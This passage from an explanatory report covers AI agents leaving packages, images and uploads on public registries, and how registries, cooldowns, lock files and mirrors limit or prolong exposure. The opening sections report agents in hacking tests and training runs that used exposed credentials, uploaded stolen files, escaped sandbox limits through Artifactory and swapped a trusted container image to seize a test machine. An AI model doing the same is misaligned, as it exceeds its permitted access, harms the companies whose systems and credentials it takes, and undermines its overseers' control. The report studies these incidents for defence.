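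Hugging Face gave more detail in a later technical timeline, which skybrian quoted in the forum post *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The company reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was a set of benchmark solutions in five datasets, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

### What remained of the uploads

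The dataset that carried the agents' commands is no longer public, but outsiders had already copied some of what the agents uploaded. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) reports that the security company's monitoring tools came across two of the agents' repositories while they were still public. The tools listed 544 files and other objects and retrieved 510 of them. The agents had uploaded all of these in under nine hours on 11 and 12 July.

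The material included the agents' own tools, stolen files and working credentials. A temporary cloud credential stayed valid for a few hours after an agent uploaded it, and a database password would work until somebody changed it. One file held 55 of Hugging Face's internal configuration records. HiddenLayer reported the credentials to the affected party and did not publish them.

Hugging Face automatically sends uploaded files to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware and shares them with security researchers. HiddenLayer, which also has copies, says that everything from the two repositories is still available to VirusTotal's subscribers. Deleting the stolen files from Hugging Face does not remove VirusTotal's copies. Some of the files are encrypted, so not every copy is readable.

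HiddenLayer sells security services and has an interest in making the episode sound dramatic, but it collected these files itself. Its collection covers only two repositories and one day of a roughly five-day intrusion. The collection can't show how many other people downloaded the files, and HiddenLayer may well have missed other uploads.

### Container images

Agents have also published container images that nobody asked for. The best account comes from a part of the same incident that has received less attention than the attack on Hugging Face.

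By 9 July, OpenAI's agents had a login for an account on an outside service that stores packages and images. OpenAI identifies the service only as Organization 1. The account belonged to a user whose credential had been exposed online. Agents used the account to publish their own container image, including its layers and tags.

The agents wanted one of OpenAI's test machines to run their image. OpenAI's machines fetched images through Artifactory, which keeps local copies of what it downloads. An agent exploited a flaw in Artifactory to make it save the agents' outside image under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym. Any machine that later requested the trusted image could have received and run the agents' version, which would have let the agent control the machine its task required it to break into. OpenAI confirmed that the swap worked but found no evidence that any machine later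 fetched the image.

The swap worked because an image's name isn't tied to its contents. The trusted name now led to a different image, so nobody had to type a new name or make a mistake to get it. Requesting the image by digest should have revealed the change.

Separately, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent used exposed credentials to add a new tag to an existing image repository at Organization 1. OpenAI gives few other details about this action. On 13 July, agents also pushed a package of Ruby code to the same outside account and got Artifactory to fetch it, as part of another attack on Artifactory. HiddenLayer found signs of a change to a container image but couldn't determine its purpose, and it is unclear whether this is connected.

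After discovering the activity on 19 July, OpenAI began preserving and then removing the public artifacts at Organization 1. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the saved files, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced after its own break-in. The same outside account had also come up in Hugging Face's investigation. If OpenAI had deleted the artifacts without saving them, the two companies might have taken longer to realise that they were investigating the same incident.

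OpenAI confirmed from its own investigation that agents published the images, so the evidence on that point is solid. But it comes from one incident at one company, in which the models were attacking a test and ran with reduced safeguards, so it doesn't show that agents often leave images on public registries such as Docker Hub.

A container image can also become harmful without anyone deciding to publish a harmful one. In the elementary-data case of spring 2026, a software project's automated workflow carried a bad PyPI release into the project's container image. If an agent publishes a bad package, it can end up in an image the same way, without the agent pushing anything to a container registry, when another project's workflow installs the latest version during a build. People who pull that image then get the package even if they have never used PyPI.

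### Ordinary coding tasks

All of these public artifacts came from tests or research, most of them from hacking tests. There is much less evidence that agents publish packages unasked during ordinary programming work. AISI says there is "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios".

The cases from OpenAI's training runs come closest to ordinary work. On 8 May, an agent needed linked files to complete a spreadsheet but couldn't reach them without internet access. It tried to get online through Artifactory and left a file there. A few days later, another agent used somebody's exposed Hugging Face token to search for a protein data file. Neither task had anything to do with hacking, and neither agent published anything on a public site. The agents that created the repository and the Space on 26 May did publish publicly, but OpenAI describes their work only as an unrelated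 research workload, so it isn't clear how ordinary it was.

In these cases, as in the hacking tests, an agent was stuck on a task that it could not complete as intended. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its hacking test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. Programmers get stuck too, often because a package is missing or a download fails. An agent that has a developer's PyPI token and can't install a package might publish it, much as SetupX faked missing packages locally. No pattern of agents publishing packages for this reason has been documented.

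Products also have protections that the tests left out. When OpenAI reran its hacking test with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. That is encouraging for ordinary users, but the test measured only attacks. A safeguard trained to spot hacking might not stop an agent from publishing a harmless package with a token the developer supplied.

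Such an upload would also be hard for outsiders to find, because it would come from the developer's own account, contain working code and look like any other release. The developer might notice it weeks later and delete it, with no reason to tell anyone. The hacking incidents became public because they set off alarms or because companies searched their own records for them, so the lack of reported ordinary cases is weak evidence that they don't happen.

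## How fast registries remove packages, and who installs them first

PyPI took less than an hour to remove the malware that Mythos 5 uploaded, but 15 outside machines had already installed it. A harmless package that an agent leaves behind might stay online for years. A published package's effect on other people depends on how long it stays available and how many machines fetch it in that time.

The exposure window is the time from a package's upload until the registry blocks or removes it. Somebody has to notice the package and report it, and then the registry has to act. PyPI's annual figures cover only the time after the report, so they make the window look shorter than it is.

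### How PyPI finds and blocks malware

PyPI's figure of 700 to 800 new projects a day is close to the busiest rate. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook, an online guide, gives a range of 8,000 to 24,000 a month. According to the guide, PyPI has one full-time safety engineer, Mike Fiedler, who works with a handful of volunteer administrators. The process has these steps:

1. Someone uploads a package, and anyone can install it immediately. PyPI automatically flags new project names that look like typosquats.
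2. Security companies and researchers download new packages and scan them for malicious code.
3. A researcher or user reports a suspicious package. Researchers whom PyPI trusts submit reports through a special interface. Since 2024, other users have had a "Report project as malware" button, which PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) says only logged-in users can see. Before that, PyPI asked people to send reports by email.
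4. PyPI's software weighs the reports, and those from trusted reporters count for more. If the reports carry enough weight, the software quarantines the project without waiting for staff. In 2024, PyPI was considering a threshold of two trusted reporters, or one trusted reporter and one ordinary user.
5. If the reports fall short of the threshold, an administrator reviews them and can quarantine the project by hand.
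6. Administrators then either clear the project or delete it. After a deletion, they often also ban the name.

A quarantined project disappears from the index that installers read, and its owner can't change the project. Administrators can reverse a quarantine, whereas deletion is practically irreversible. This makes automatic action much less risky, since a mistake takes a legitimate project offline for some hours instead of erasing its whole history. Since 2025, PyPI has also published each project's status in a form that installers and mirrors (servers that keep copies of the registry) can read.

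The 2024 design quarantines a whole project, so blocking a bad release of a hijacked package also blocks the good ones. PyPI accepted this because most malware arrives as a new project with a single release.

*One Detector Fits All* (2025) shows how much work it takes for outsiders to scan a registry. Its detector scanned 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. Each day it found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised two false alarms. A person can easily check two false alarms a day, but they were nearly half of all alarms, so blocking every flagged package without human review would have blocked many innocent projects.

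Scanning a package and reviewing a report are both quick. The detector in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) takes 34 seconds per package on average. PyPI's staff handled over 95% of malware issues in under a minute each in 2024, according to an article by the security company Socket. Most of the exposure window is therefore probably spent waiting for a scanner to reach the package or for a person to look at a report.

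### npm and Docker Hub

npm's malware scan takes place before anyone can install a new package, so the exposure window is zero for anything it catches. If the scan misses a package, npm depends on later reports, much like PyPI. The removal times given below for npm come from outside researchers, and most of the incidents they measured probably predate the scan, so they can't show how much it helps.

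npm has far more malware to deal with. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) covers a report by the security company ReversingLabs, which counted over 10,000 malicious open-source packages that year. About 90% were on npm. The number on PyPI fell from 1,575 in 2024 to 891.

The studies that measured removal times on PyPI and npm don't cover Docker Hub, where an exposure window is harder to define. A publisher can move a tag from a bad image back to a good one, which protects most users before Docker does anything. But someone who requests the bad image by its digest may still get it.

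A Docker build can also install a bad PyPI release into the image, as in the elementary-data case. After attackers hijacked the Python package litellm in March 2026, LiteLLM's *Security Update* warned anyone who had built a Docker image on the day of the attack with an install command that didn't specify a version.

### Two hijacked packages in March 2026

litellm lets programs call many companies' AI models, and telnyx connects programs to a telephone and messaging service. Attackers used a stolen token to publish versions of both that collected credentials. PyPI gives these times:

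| | litellm | telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1h 19m | 1h 45m |
| First report to quarantine | 1h 12m | 1h 57m |
| Total exposure window | 2h 32m | 3h 42m |

(The litellm figures differ from the total by a minute, presumably because of rounding.)

About half of each window passed before anyone reported the package. Even if PyPI had acted immediately on the first report in each case, litellm would have been exposed for over an hour and telnyx for nearly two.

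PyPI's software quarantined telnyx automatically, but the time from first report to quarantine was 45 minutes longer than for litellm, which 13 users had reported. PyPI doesn't explain the difference, but the software may have had to wait for a second trusted reporter. Requiring fewer trusted reporters would have been faster, but it would also make it easier to take a legitimate package offline with a mistaken or dishonest report.

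Other accounts give different windows for litellm. The day after the attack, FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* put the window at 46 minutes and counted 46,996 downloads of the bad versions. The maintainers warned anyone who had installed or upgraded litellm with pip between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, a window of more than five hours. PyPI's figure is probably the most reliable, since PyPI imposed the quarantine and published its account later. The maintainers' longer window makes sense as a precaution, because a false alarm harms users less than a missed infection.

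### Removal times in general

In its review of the year, PyPI (2025) says it processed more than 2,000 malware reports. It handled 66% of them within four hours and 92% within 24 hours, and a few complex cases took up to four days. These times are counted from when a package is reported. The *Handbook* notes that malicious releases of a package called num2words were on PyPI for hours before anyone reported them.

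PyPI has become faster at removing malware. In its *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023), most responses took less than about eight hours, with a long tail of slower ones. In 2024, Fiedler said that malware that used to stay up for months was now gone within hours, often within minutes.

These response times don't include malware that nobody reports. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads in that time. Such cases may be rarer now, but nobody can count those still undiscovered.

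*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 package hijackings from 2018 to 2026, ten on npm and two on PyPI, in which attackers used stolen credentials. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and the longest known case lasted 2.5 days. About half of the removal times are upper bounds, so the true median may be lower. The best-known recent npm attacks had similar timelines. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) says that researchers discovered the malicious versions of axios, a package with over 100 million weekly downloads, after roughly three hours. The packages in the s1ngularity attack were live for around four hours.

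A median of three hours probably overstates how fast registries usually act, because these incidents mostly involve famous packages that many people watch. Santos-Grueiro also examined 4,229 malicious versions of established npm packages, including obscure ones. A public advisory appeared within a day of release for 76% of them, and within 30 days for 90%. Advisories often come out after the removal, so registries may have removed these versions sooner.

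Registries can also be quick to remove new packages that exist only to carry malware. DQ Channels, a trade publication, reports that npm removed the malicious version of one such package, ambar-src, within five hours in February 2026. But this is a single case that a security company chose to publicise.

### How many litellm installs took the bad version

During the 2 hours and 32 minutes that the bad versions of litellm were available, users downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI compared this with the package's normal traffic of 15 to 20 million installs a week. Taking the middle of that range:

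- The normal rate is about 1,700 installs a minute.
- Over 152 minutes, that makes 1,700 × 152, or about 258,000 installs.
- The bad versions' share is 119,000 ÷ 258,000, or about 46%.

At 15 million installs a week, the share would be 53%, and at 20 million it would be 39%. PyPI estimates the share at roughly 40% to 50%. The calculation also assumes installs are spread evenly over the week. The attack happened on a Tuesday, and if weekdays are busier than weekends, the real share was lower.

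Nearly half of all installs, then, took the newest version, even though it was only minutes or hours old. Many of the people who ran them had probably never chosen litellm. FutureSearch found 2,337 PyPI packages that directly depend on it, and 88% of them allowed the bad versions, usually by specifying only a minimum version or no version at all. Anyone who freshly installed one of these packages during the window could have received the malware as a dependency.

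There may have been fewer victims than the 119,000 downloads suggest. A build server, which automatically assembles and tests software, may download the same package many times a day, and some machines may have fetched both bad versions.

Whether the malware ran also depended on the version. According to FutureSearch, version 1.82.8 ran its malicious code as soon as pip installed it. Version 1.82.7 ran it only if a program loaded litellm's proxy server, a component that many users don't need. FutureSearch counted 32,464 downloads of 1.82.8 and 14,532 of 1.82.7 in the first 46 minutes.

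FutureSearch treats each of the 23,142 pip downloads of 1.82.8 as a separate environment where the malware ran. That count is probably too high, since pip can download a package without installing it, and some of those environments must have belonged to researchers investigating the attack. But it is likely much more accurate than a similar count for an unknown package would be, because about 99% of the downloads of 1.82.8 came through pip or uv, another installer, and only about 1% came from mirrors and all other sources.

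### Who downloads a new package

A new package that nobody has heard of still gets downloads. According to npm's *numeric precision matters*, the registry counts every package file it successfully serves, including those it sends to build servers, mirrors and robots that analyse every package.

The security company Tenable measured this background traffic in May 2026 by publishing harmless test packages on npm. According to Tenable's *Download pumping*, the plainest package averaged about 136 downloads per version. A package with an install script averaged about 142, and one whose script changed with each version averaged about 158. Tenable had expected scripts to attract more scanners, since attackers often hide malware in them, but the effect was small. Eriksen's estimate of 60 to 100 first-day downloads was somewhat lower.

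A new malicious npm package that was downloaded 150 times before its removal may therefore have had no victims. Security companies often quote such download counts without subtracting background downloads.

PyPI's logs are more informative because they record which program made each download. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2026) used this to exclude downloads by known mirrors and other bots from data collected in 2023. In a random sample of 50,000 PyPI packages, more than half had fewer than five human downloads. The median for the other 23,965 was about 20.

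A download counts as "human" here if it came through an installer that people use, such as pip. The filter removes programs that only copy packages, but it can't tell a developer from a security scanner that installs packages to test them for malware. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that build servers may still be in the data.

*Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports 219 new malicious packages on PyPI, which had 39,420 downloads in three months, an average of 180 each. If that total includes downloads by mirrors and scanners, most of the packages may have reached hardly anyone. A few packages could also have had many victims, which the average would not show. Chainguard's *Hunting malware on package repositories* states that most malware packages affect few or no actual users.

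These first downloaders face different risks. A mirror stores the file without ever running it. A scanner may run it on purpose, ideally in an isolated environment with nothing worth stealing. A build server runs it automatically, often with access to a company's credentials. Of the 219 malicious packages, 94.4% used install-time code and 4.2% ran when a program imported them, so for most of them, installing the package was enough to run the malicious code.

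Because of this difference in audience, removal speed matters much more for some packages than for others. litellm's bad versions were downloaded almost 800 times a minute while they were up. An unknown package might be online for a day and be downloaded only by scanners. A package with an invented name can fall anywhere between these extremes, depending on how far the name has already spread. `huggingface-cli` probably got many downloads because people and documents were already using the name.

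### Harmless packages that nobody reports

The removal times above measure how quickly registries act on malware, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a registry would remove working, harmless code that an agent uploaded by accident.

Detectors look for suspicious behaviour, such as contacting websites and starting other programs, but legitimate programs do these things too. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) points out that malicious and benign packages call the same operating system functions, so every detector has to infer the intent behind the calls. The better a detector is at this, the less likely it is to flag a harmless package created by accident.

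*MalGuard* (2025) shows what happens when a detector does flag one. Its researchers scanned 64,348 PyPI packages and found 144 suspicious ones, of which 113 proved to be malicious. The other 31 were 25 test demos that users had uploaded and 6 pranks, such as a package that displays "Crazy Thursday" messages. A date-handling package left behind by an agent would belong with the test demos. The reviewers classed those as false positives, which is correct for malware detection but leaves them online. (They did report the pranks to PyPI.)

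Even a large spam campaign can go unnoticed for a long time. OffSeq's *Over 67,000 Fake npm Packages Flood Registry in Worm-Like Spam Attack* quotes the security company Endor Labs as saying that tens of thousands of junk packages survived on npm for almost two years. The packages contained a script that did nothing unless a user ran it by hand. Scanners concentrate on what a package does during installation, when these packages did nothing.

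The closest available measure of how long registries take to remove harmless packages is how quickly PyPI handles disputes over project names. In 2025, PyPI processed over 500 requests about who should keep a name and first reviewed them in just under a week on average, down from an earlier backlog of nine months. That is still much slower than the response to malware, and a first review isn't a decision. Someone also has to file the request. An account owner who notices the package can delete it more quickly, but if no one notices it, it may stay available indefinitely.

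### Lock files

Users can also protect themselves against bad packages without waiting for the registry. A lock file records the exact version of every package a project uses, along with a checksum, a short code calculated from the package file's contents. The installer fetches those versions and rejects any file that doesn't match its checksum. A plain list of version numbers, such as the output of `pip freeze`, has no checksums, so PyPI doesn't count it as a lock file.

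FutureSearch says that projects with a lock file from before the litellm attack were safe if nobody regenerated it during the exposure window. A lock file therefore protects existing dependencies however long the window lasts, unless someone updates them, because the installer then looks for newer versions and writes them into the file.

A lock file also can't help with a package the project has never used. When an agent adds an invented name to a project, the installer looks it up, takes the version it finds and records it in the lock file. Later installs from that lock file use the same slopsquatted package.

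A library's lock file protects the people who build the library, but not those who install it, because their installers use the looser version requirements in the library's published description. Only 9% of the packages that depend on litellm required one exact, safe version in their published descriptions. If every library required exact versions, two libraries that needed different versions of the same package could not be installed together.

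### How much of the window a cooldown covers

A dependency cooldown blocks any version younger than a set age, which gives the registry time to remove bad releases. On 24 March, the day of the litellm attack, an installer with a three-day cooldown would have skipped both bad versions and chosen the newest one from before 21 March. The registry removed the bad versions well before they were three days old.

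Most major installers now offer this. pnpm and Yarn, two alternatives to npm's own installer, added it in September 2025, and npm followed in February 2026. uv accepts a setting such as "3 days", and PyPI announced that pip would too from version 26.1. Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates to a project's dependencies, has had a cooldown since July 2025.

Santos-Grueiro calculated how many of the 41 malicious releases a cooldown would have kept out. The census of malicious npm versions gives a more pessimistic comparison:

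| Length of cooldown | Reconstructed releases kept out (of 41) | npm versions with a public advisory by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 | 76% |
| 7 days | 40 | 83% |
| 30 days | 40 | 90% |

The one release that even 30 days doesn't cover has no known removal time, so it isn't necessarily a failure. The percentages probably understate the protection, because advisories can lag behind removals.

Most of the benefit of waiting to install a new release comes from the first day. Datadog says that even a 12-hour wait would have stopped the axios and s1ngularity attacks from spreading, and the same is true of litellm and telnyx. Datadog recommends waiting a week, which leaves time for slower detection.

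Whether the cooldown is strict matters a great deal for invented names. pnpm has applied a one-day cooldown by default since version 11, but Santos-Grueiro describes this default as loose because it allows a younger version when no version is old enough. This works well for established packages, which have older versions to fall back on. A newly registered name has none, so pnpm's default would install a slopsquatted package minutes after its upload. Recent versions of pnpm enforce the cooldown strictly if the user sets it explicitly.

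Even a strict cooldown only postpones the install. If an attacker had registered `react-codeshift` instead of Eriksen, a seven-day cooldown would have blocked it for a week, which is useful if scanners find the malware in that time. A harmless package that nobody is looking for would still be available to install after the week.

Relatively few projects use cooldowns. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot and found that only 135 (9%) adopted its cooldown between July 2025 and April 2026. Seven days was by far the most common length. One further repository had misspelled the setting's name, so its cooldown had no effect. Datadog found that half of the organisations it examined used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

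A cooldown is also easy to bypass by accident. Paterson points out in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that a project's setting doesn't apply when a developer runs `pip install litellm` outside the project. PyPI recommends setting the cooldown for the whole machine. An agent that works in a fresh environment for each task would also need the setting in each one.

### Delayed fixes and free riders

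A cooldown also delays good releases. Willison (2025) notes that if a new version fixes a security flaw, an attacker could exploit the flaw while users wait to install the fix.

According to PyPI, the update tools Dependabot and Renovate ignore the cooldown by default for security updates, and pip users can override it for a single install. PyPI advises combining cooldowns with a scanner that checks for known vulnerabilities, so that urgent fixes aren't delayed.

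If a release can skip the cooldown because it fixes a vulnerability, an attacker could report a fake vulnerability and present malware as the fix. Readers debated this possible loophole in the comments on *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026). One replied that this would draw attention to the malicious release, which attackers usually want to avoid. That seems right for now, but attackers might try it if cooldowns became common enough to justify the extra effort.

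Paterson also objects to cooldowns on moral grounds, arguing that they work by "free-riding on the pain and suffering of others", because people without a cooldown install the malware first and discover the problem for everybody else. By this reasoning, if everyone waited a week, nobody would find the malware during that week.

William Woodruff replied that security companies, which have a financial incentive to find malware quickly, do most of the detecting and don't wait for a cooldown. Woodruff has worked on several of PyPI's security features, and his November 2025 blog post helped popularise cooldowns.

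The evidence is mixed but favours Woodruff overall. Scanners download new packages almost at once, and trusted reporters triggered the quarantine of telnyx. The litellm attack fits Paterson's argument better. PyPI says that 13 reports from concerned users sped up its response, and FutureSearch says the attack became visible because a bug in the malware overloaded the machines it infected. Without those early victims, the scanners might have taken longer. Universal cooldowns would therefore lose some early warnings, especially about malware that does nothing suspicious during installation, which Datadog expects patient attackers to write.

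Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry holds each new package for some days before the public can install it. Meanwhile, scanners could examine the package, and the registry could alert the package's maintainers to a release they hadn't made. The queue would protect everybody without requiring them to configure anything. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already makes new packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing edition.

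A queue would also help with accidental uploads in a way that cooldowns can't. If an agent published a package by mistake, its operator could withdraw it before any ordinary user had a copy, so the upload would be largely reversible for those few days. The operator would have to notice the mistake in time, perhaps from the registry's notification. But if the agent had opened the account itself, that notification would go to the agent's own email address.

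Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better but doubts that registries could easily introduce one now that developers expect instant publication. One of Brockmeier's readers, who maintains small libraries, said that a developer who adds a feature to a library often needs it in another project the same day, and that the delays would add up across a chain of three or four libraries. Brockmeier wrote that, as of April 2026, PyPI and similar registries had not announced plans for upload queues. npm's malware scan now works like a very short queue, but five minutes gives outside researchers and maintainers almost no time to react.

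## What removing a package does not undo

Removing a package from a registry stops new downloads from that registry, but it does not delete copies elsewhere or undo the effects of any code that ran. Removal can also create a new problem by leaving the package's name free for a stranger to take.

### Yanking, unpublishing, deleting and quarantining

Registries have several ways to withdraw a package, some much weaker than others:

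| Action | Who can do it | Does the registry still supply the package? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yank a release (PyPI) | The publisher | Only to users who ask for that exact version | Yes |
| Deprecate (npm) | The publisher | Yes, with a warning | Yes |
| Quarantine (PyPI) | PyPI | No | Yes, PyPI's administrators |
| Unpublish (npm) | The publisher, under conditions | No | No |
| Delete (PyPI) | The project's owner or PyPI | No | No |
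| Delete an image or repository (Docker Hub) | The publisher | No | No |

PyPI's *Yanking* recommends yanking releases that are broken or have a security flaw. Installers skip a yanked release unless the user has asked for exactly that version. This keeps projects that require that exact version working, as yanking is meant to do, but it makes yanking a poor response to malware because those projects still install it.

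A project's owner can delete it from PyPI at any time. A 2024 Python Enhancement Proposal would have allowed deletion only within 72 hours of an upload, and left yanking as the option after that. Its sponsors withdrew it in September 2025 because such proposals turned out not to be the right way to set PyPI policy. On its help page, PyPI describes deletion as irreversible "without exception", but in a footnote to its 2024 post on quarantine, it says administrators can reconstruct some records after a severe catastrophe, slowly and with difficulty. PyPI can now quarantine a single release without blocking the rest of the project, which the 2024 quarantine design couldn't do.

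npm is stricter with publishers. They can unpublish a new package within 72 hours if no other package on the registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. Background traffic alone could exceed that limit. Judging by Tenable's test packages, an agent that published three versions in a week might pass 300 without a single real user. The owner could then deprecate the package, which leaves it available with a warning, or wait for the downloads to fall. (npm can still remove malware itself.)

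On Docker Hub, deleting a repository deletes every image in it, and Docker's *Delete a repository* warns that this can't be undone. Publishers can also delete single images. Moving a tag leaves the old image available by digest, as Docker notes. Publishers can make tags immutable, which stops a hijacker from overwriting them but also prevents anyone from deleting the tag of an image pushed by mistake.

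Docker may still hold an image after a customer deletes it. In March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious images of Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. According to Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026), Aqua deleted the last of these images at 01:26 UTC on 23 March, and Docker quarantined the images' content for its own investigation 14 hours later. Docker evidently still had the content, even if the customer could no longer restore it.

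### What happens to the name

Deleting a PyPI project frees its name for anyone to register, unless the administrators ban it.

Suppose the agent that published date-handling code on PyPI also put the install command in a public setup guide. The programmer deletes the package but misses the guide. A stranger can now register the name, and everyone who follows the guide will install the stranger's code. Deleting a harmless package has produced the same situation as an invented name that persists in other people's repositories. The programmer would do better to keep the project and yank every release, which holds the name and stops ordinary installs.

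npm blocks a fully unpublished package's name for 24 hours, which gives the owner only a day to find such references. But npm never accepts the same name and version number twice, much like PyPI's rule on file names. A user who has recorded the exact version and its checksum is therefore safe from a new owner's code, unlike a user who asks for the package by name alone.

### Mirrors, caches and images

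PyPI mirrors copy new packages from PyPI at intervals. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found many malicious packages on mirrors around the world and explained that some mirror software, such as Bandersnatch, may not copy deletions. PyPI recommends Bandersnatch for running a mirror.

*IntelliRadar* (2024) reports more than 1,000 malicious packages on PyPI mirrors on 1 May 2024. The Tsinghua mirror in China had 781 of them and Aliyun's had one, so the problem probably depends a lot on how each mirror operates. At that time, PyPI did not formally notify mirrors when it removed a package. PyPI (2025) now publishes project statuses, but these include quarantine and not deletion, so a mirror still has to detect deleted projects itself.

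Not every removed package survives in public. For *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024), researchers compiled a list of 23,730 malicious packages and searched 23 mirrors for the ones registries had removed. They ended up with the code of 9,141 packages and only a name and version number for each of the other 14,589. Some of those may still exist in places the researchers couldn't search, such as companies' private caches.

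Many companies download packages through a cache, such as the Artifactory service that OpenAI's agents exploited. The cache can keep supplying a package after the registry deletes it. Docker told Trivy users to check their caches and registry mirrors, as well as their own machines, for the malicious images.

Lock files can prolong the problem. If a project added a bad version before the registry removed it, the lock file still lists that version, and the package manager will try to install it every time somebody sets up the project. If a cache still holds the file, the install will succeed, and the checksum will match because it is the same malicious file. If no cache has it, the install fails, which is safer but stops work until somebody corrects the lock file.

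Container images can keep a bad component for even longer, since each image has its own copy. In March 2024, a backdoor was discovered in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools. *Persistent Risk* (2025), by the security company Binarly, found that some Docker Hub images still contained the backdoor in August 2025. According to TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images*, Binarly found 35 such images, some built on top of others, and had looked only at images based on Debian.

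Debian declined to remove its own affected images. It considers them outdated, says nobody should use them, and is keeping them as "historical artifacts". That seems reasonable for people who choose an image by hand, but an old build script that names one of those images will still fetch it.

### A Go module that outlived its source

The two best-documented cases of this kind of persistence are a malicious module for the Go programming language and Anthropic's accidental release of Claude Code's source code. Neither was published by an agent acting on its own, but an agent's upload would persist in the same way.

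Go developers publish modules, Go's equivalent of packages, by putting them in a public code repository, usually on GitHub. By default, the `go` command downloads them through a mirror that Google runs. The mirror saves a copy of a version when someone first requests it, and can keep serving that copy even after the developer changes or deletes the original.

*Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) describes how an attacker exploited this. In November 2021, the attacker published `boltdb-go/bolt`, a backdoored imitation of the popular database module `boltdb/bolt`. Once the mirror had saved it, the attacker changed the version's label on GitHub to point to clean code. Anyone who inspected the repository saw nothing wrong, while the `go` command kept downloading the malicious copy. The mirror was still serving that copy when Boychenko, a researcher at the security company Socket, reported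 the module in February 2025. Google has since removed it.

Boychenko doesn't say how many people installed the module. More than 8,000 packages depend on the genuine one, which indicates how attractive the name was to imitate but not how many victims there were.

The mirror worked as intended. The Go team's *Go Module Mirror, Index, and Checksum Database* explains that the mirror keeps content where possible so that deleting a repository doesn't break other people's software. Developers who regret a release can publish a new version that "retracts" the old one and hides it from the `go` command. Retraction helps with honest mistakes, but an attacker has no reason to use it.

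In *Beyond Takedown*, Bae and Yagemann (2026) looked for the same effect in a larger campaign, in which attackers copied legitimate Go modules and added malware. They identified 2,289 malicious versions, 1,586 of them from repositories that had disappeared from GitHub by August 2025. They report that at least 99.4% of those 1,586 versions remained available through the mirror.

That percentage is less informative than it looks because Bae and Yagemann downloaded the modules in July but didn't check GitHub until August. Many of the repositories may still have been online when the mirror served the copies. They also ran a test that avoided this problem, using 74 repositories that were already gone in June, and the mirror served all 74 in July. But that test included only modules they had managed to download in July, and with the repositories gone, the mirror was the only likely source, so the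 100% result was almost guaranteed.

Of all the malicious repositories that Bae and Yagemann had found by searching GitHub, 598 were gone in June, but the mirror was still serving modules from at least 74 of those 598 (12%). Most of the others had probably never entered the mirror, because nobody had requested them through it. Deleting a repository doesn't remove the mirror's copy, but the share of deleted modules that survive this way is uncertain. After the researchers reported their findings, the Go team dealt with 1,377 of the versions on the mirror.

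### Entries in public logs

Go also keeps a public database of checksums. Cox and Valsorda (2019) designed it in *Proposal* to cover every publicly available module, so that the `go` command can detect when a version's code has changed. A checksum stays in the database even if the module becomes unavailable. A separate public index lists each version's name and when the mirror first saved it.

These entries contain no code, so nobody can install malware from them, and they are useful to investigators. Bae and Yagemann relied on the index to find modules whose repositories were gone. Malware databases keep similar entries, and OSV still has one for `mlflow-ui`, the package that outsiders link to the Mythos 5 run. The main drawback is that a name can reveal something confidential. If an agent names a module after an unannounced product, the name stays in the index even after the module is deleted.

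### The Claude Code source

On 30 March 2026, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, its coding agent, on npm. The package accidentally included a source map, a file that lets a reader turn a program's compressed code back into the original. The original had more than 512,000 lines in about 1,900 files. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the leak was caused by human error in packaging and exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

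Security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file on 31 March and posted about it on X. Within hours, people had copied the code to several GitHub repositories, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). Anthropic promptly removed the version from npm, but *Inside Claude Code* says that users had already forked the code (made their own linked copies) more than 40,000 times.

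Anthropic then used copyright law to try to remove the copies. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* describes over 8,100 takedown requests. Ars Technica reports more precisely that Anthropic's notice named one repository and nearly 100 of its forks, and that GitHub extended the takedown to a network of 8,100 repositories. These included many legitimate forks of Anthropic's official public repository. Anthropic and GitHub reversed the takedowns of those forks, and copies of the leaked code continued to spread.

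Removing a package quickly helps less when it contains a secret than when it contains malware. Each install of a malicious package harms another machine, so removing it after an hour still protects everyone who would have installed it later. With a secret, the first person to copy and repost it does most of the damage. If an agent publishes a company's private code by mistake, deleting the package is still sensible, but the company should assume that the code is now public.

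### Credentials and data

Removing a malicious package doesn't recover anything its code has already taken. Mythos 5 used credentials from its package to enter a security vendor's database, and removing the package would not have invalidated those credentials. Accounts can also outlast the run that created them. In AISI's tests, later agents reused GitHub accounts from earlier runs.

In the Trivy case, Aqua deleted the first malicious image on 19 March at 22:20 UTC. About five hours later the attackers pointed the "latest" tag at malicious content again, and more images followed on 22 March. Docker's advice to revoke all credentials at the same time suggests that the attackers still had working credentials after the first cleanup.

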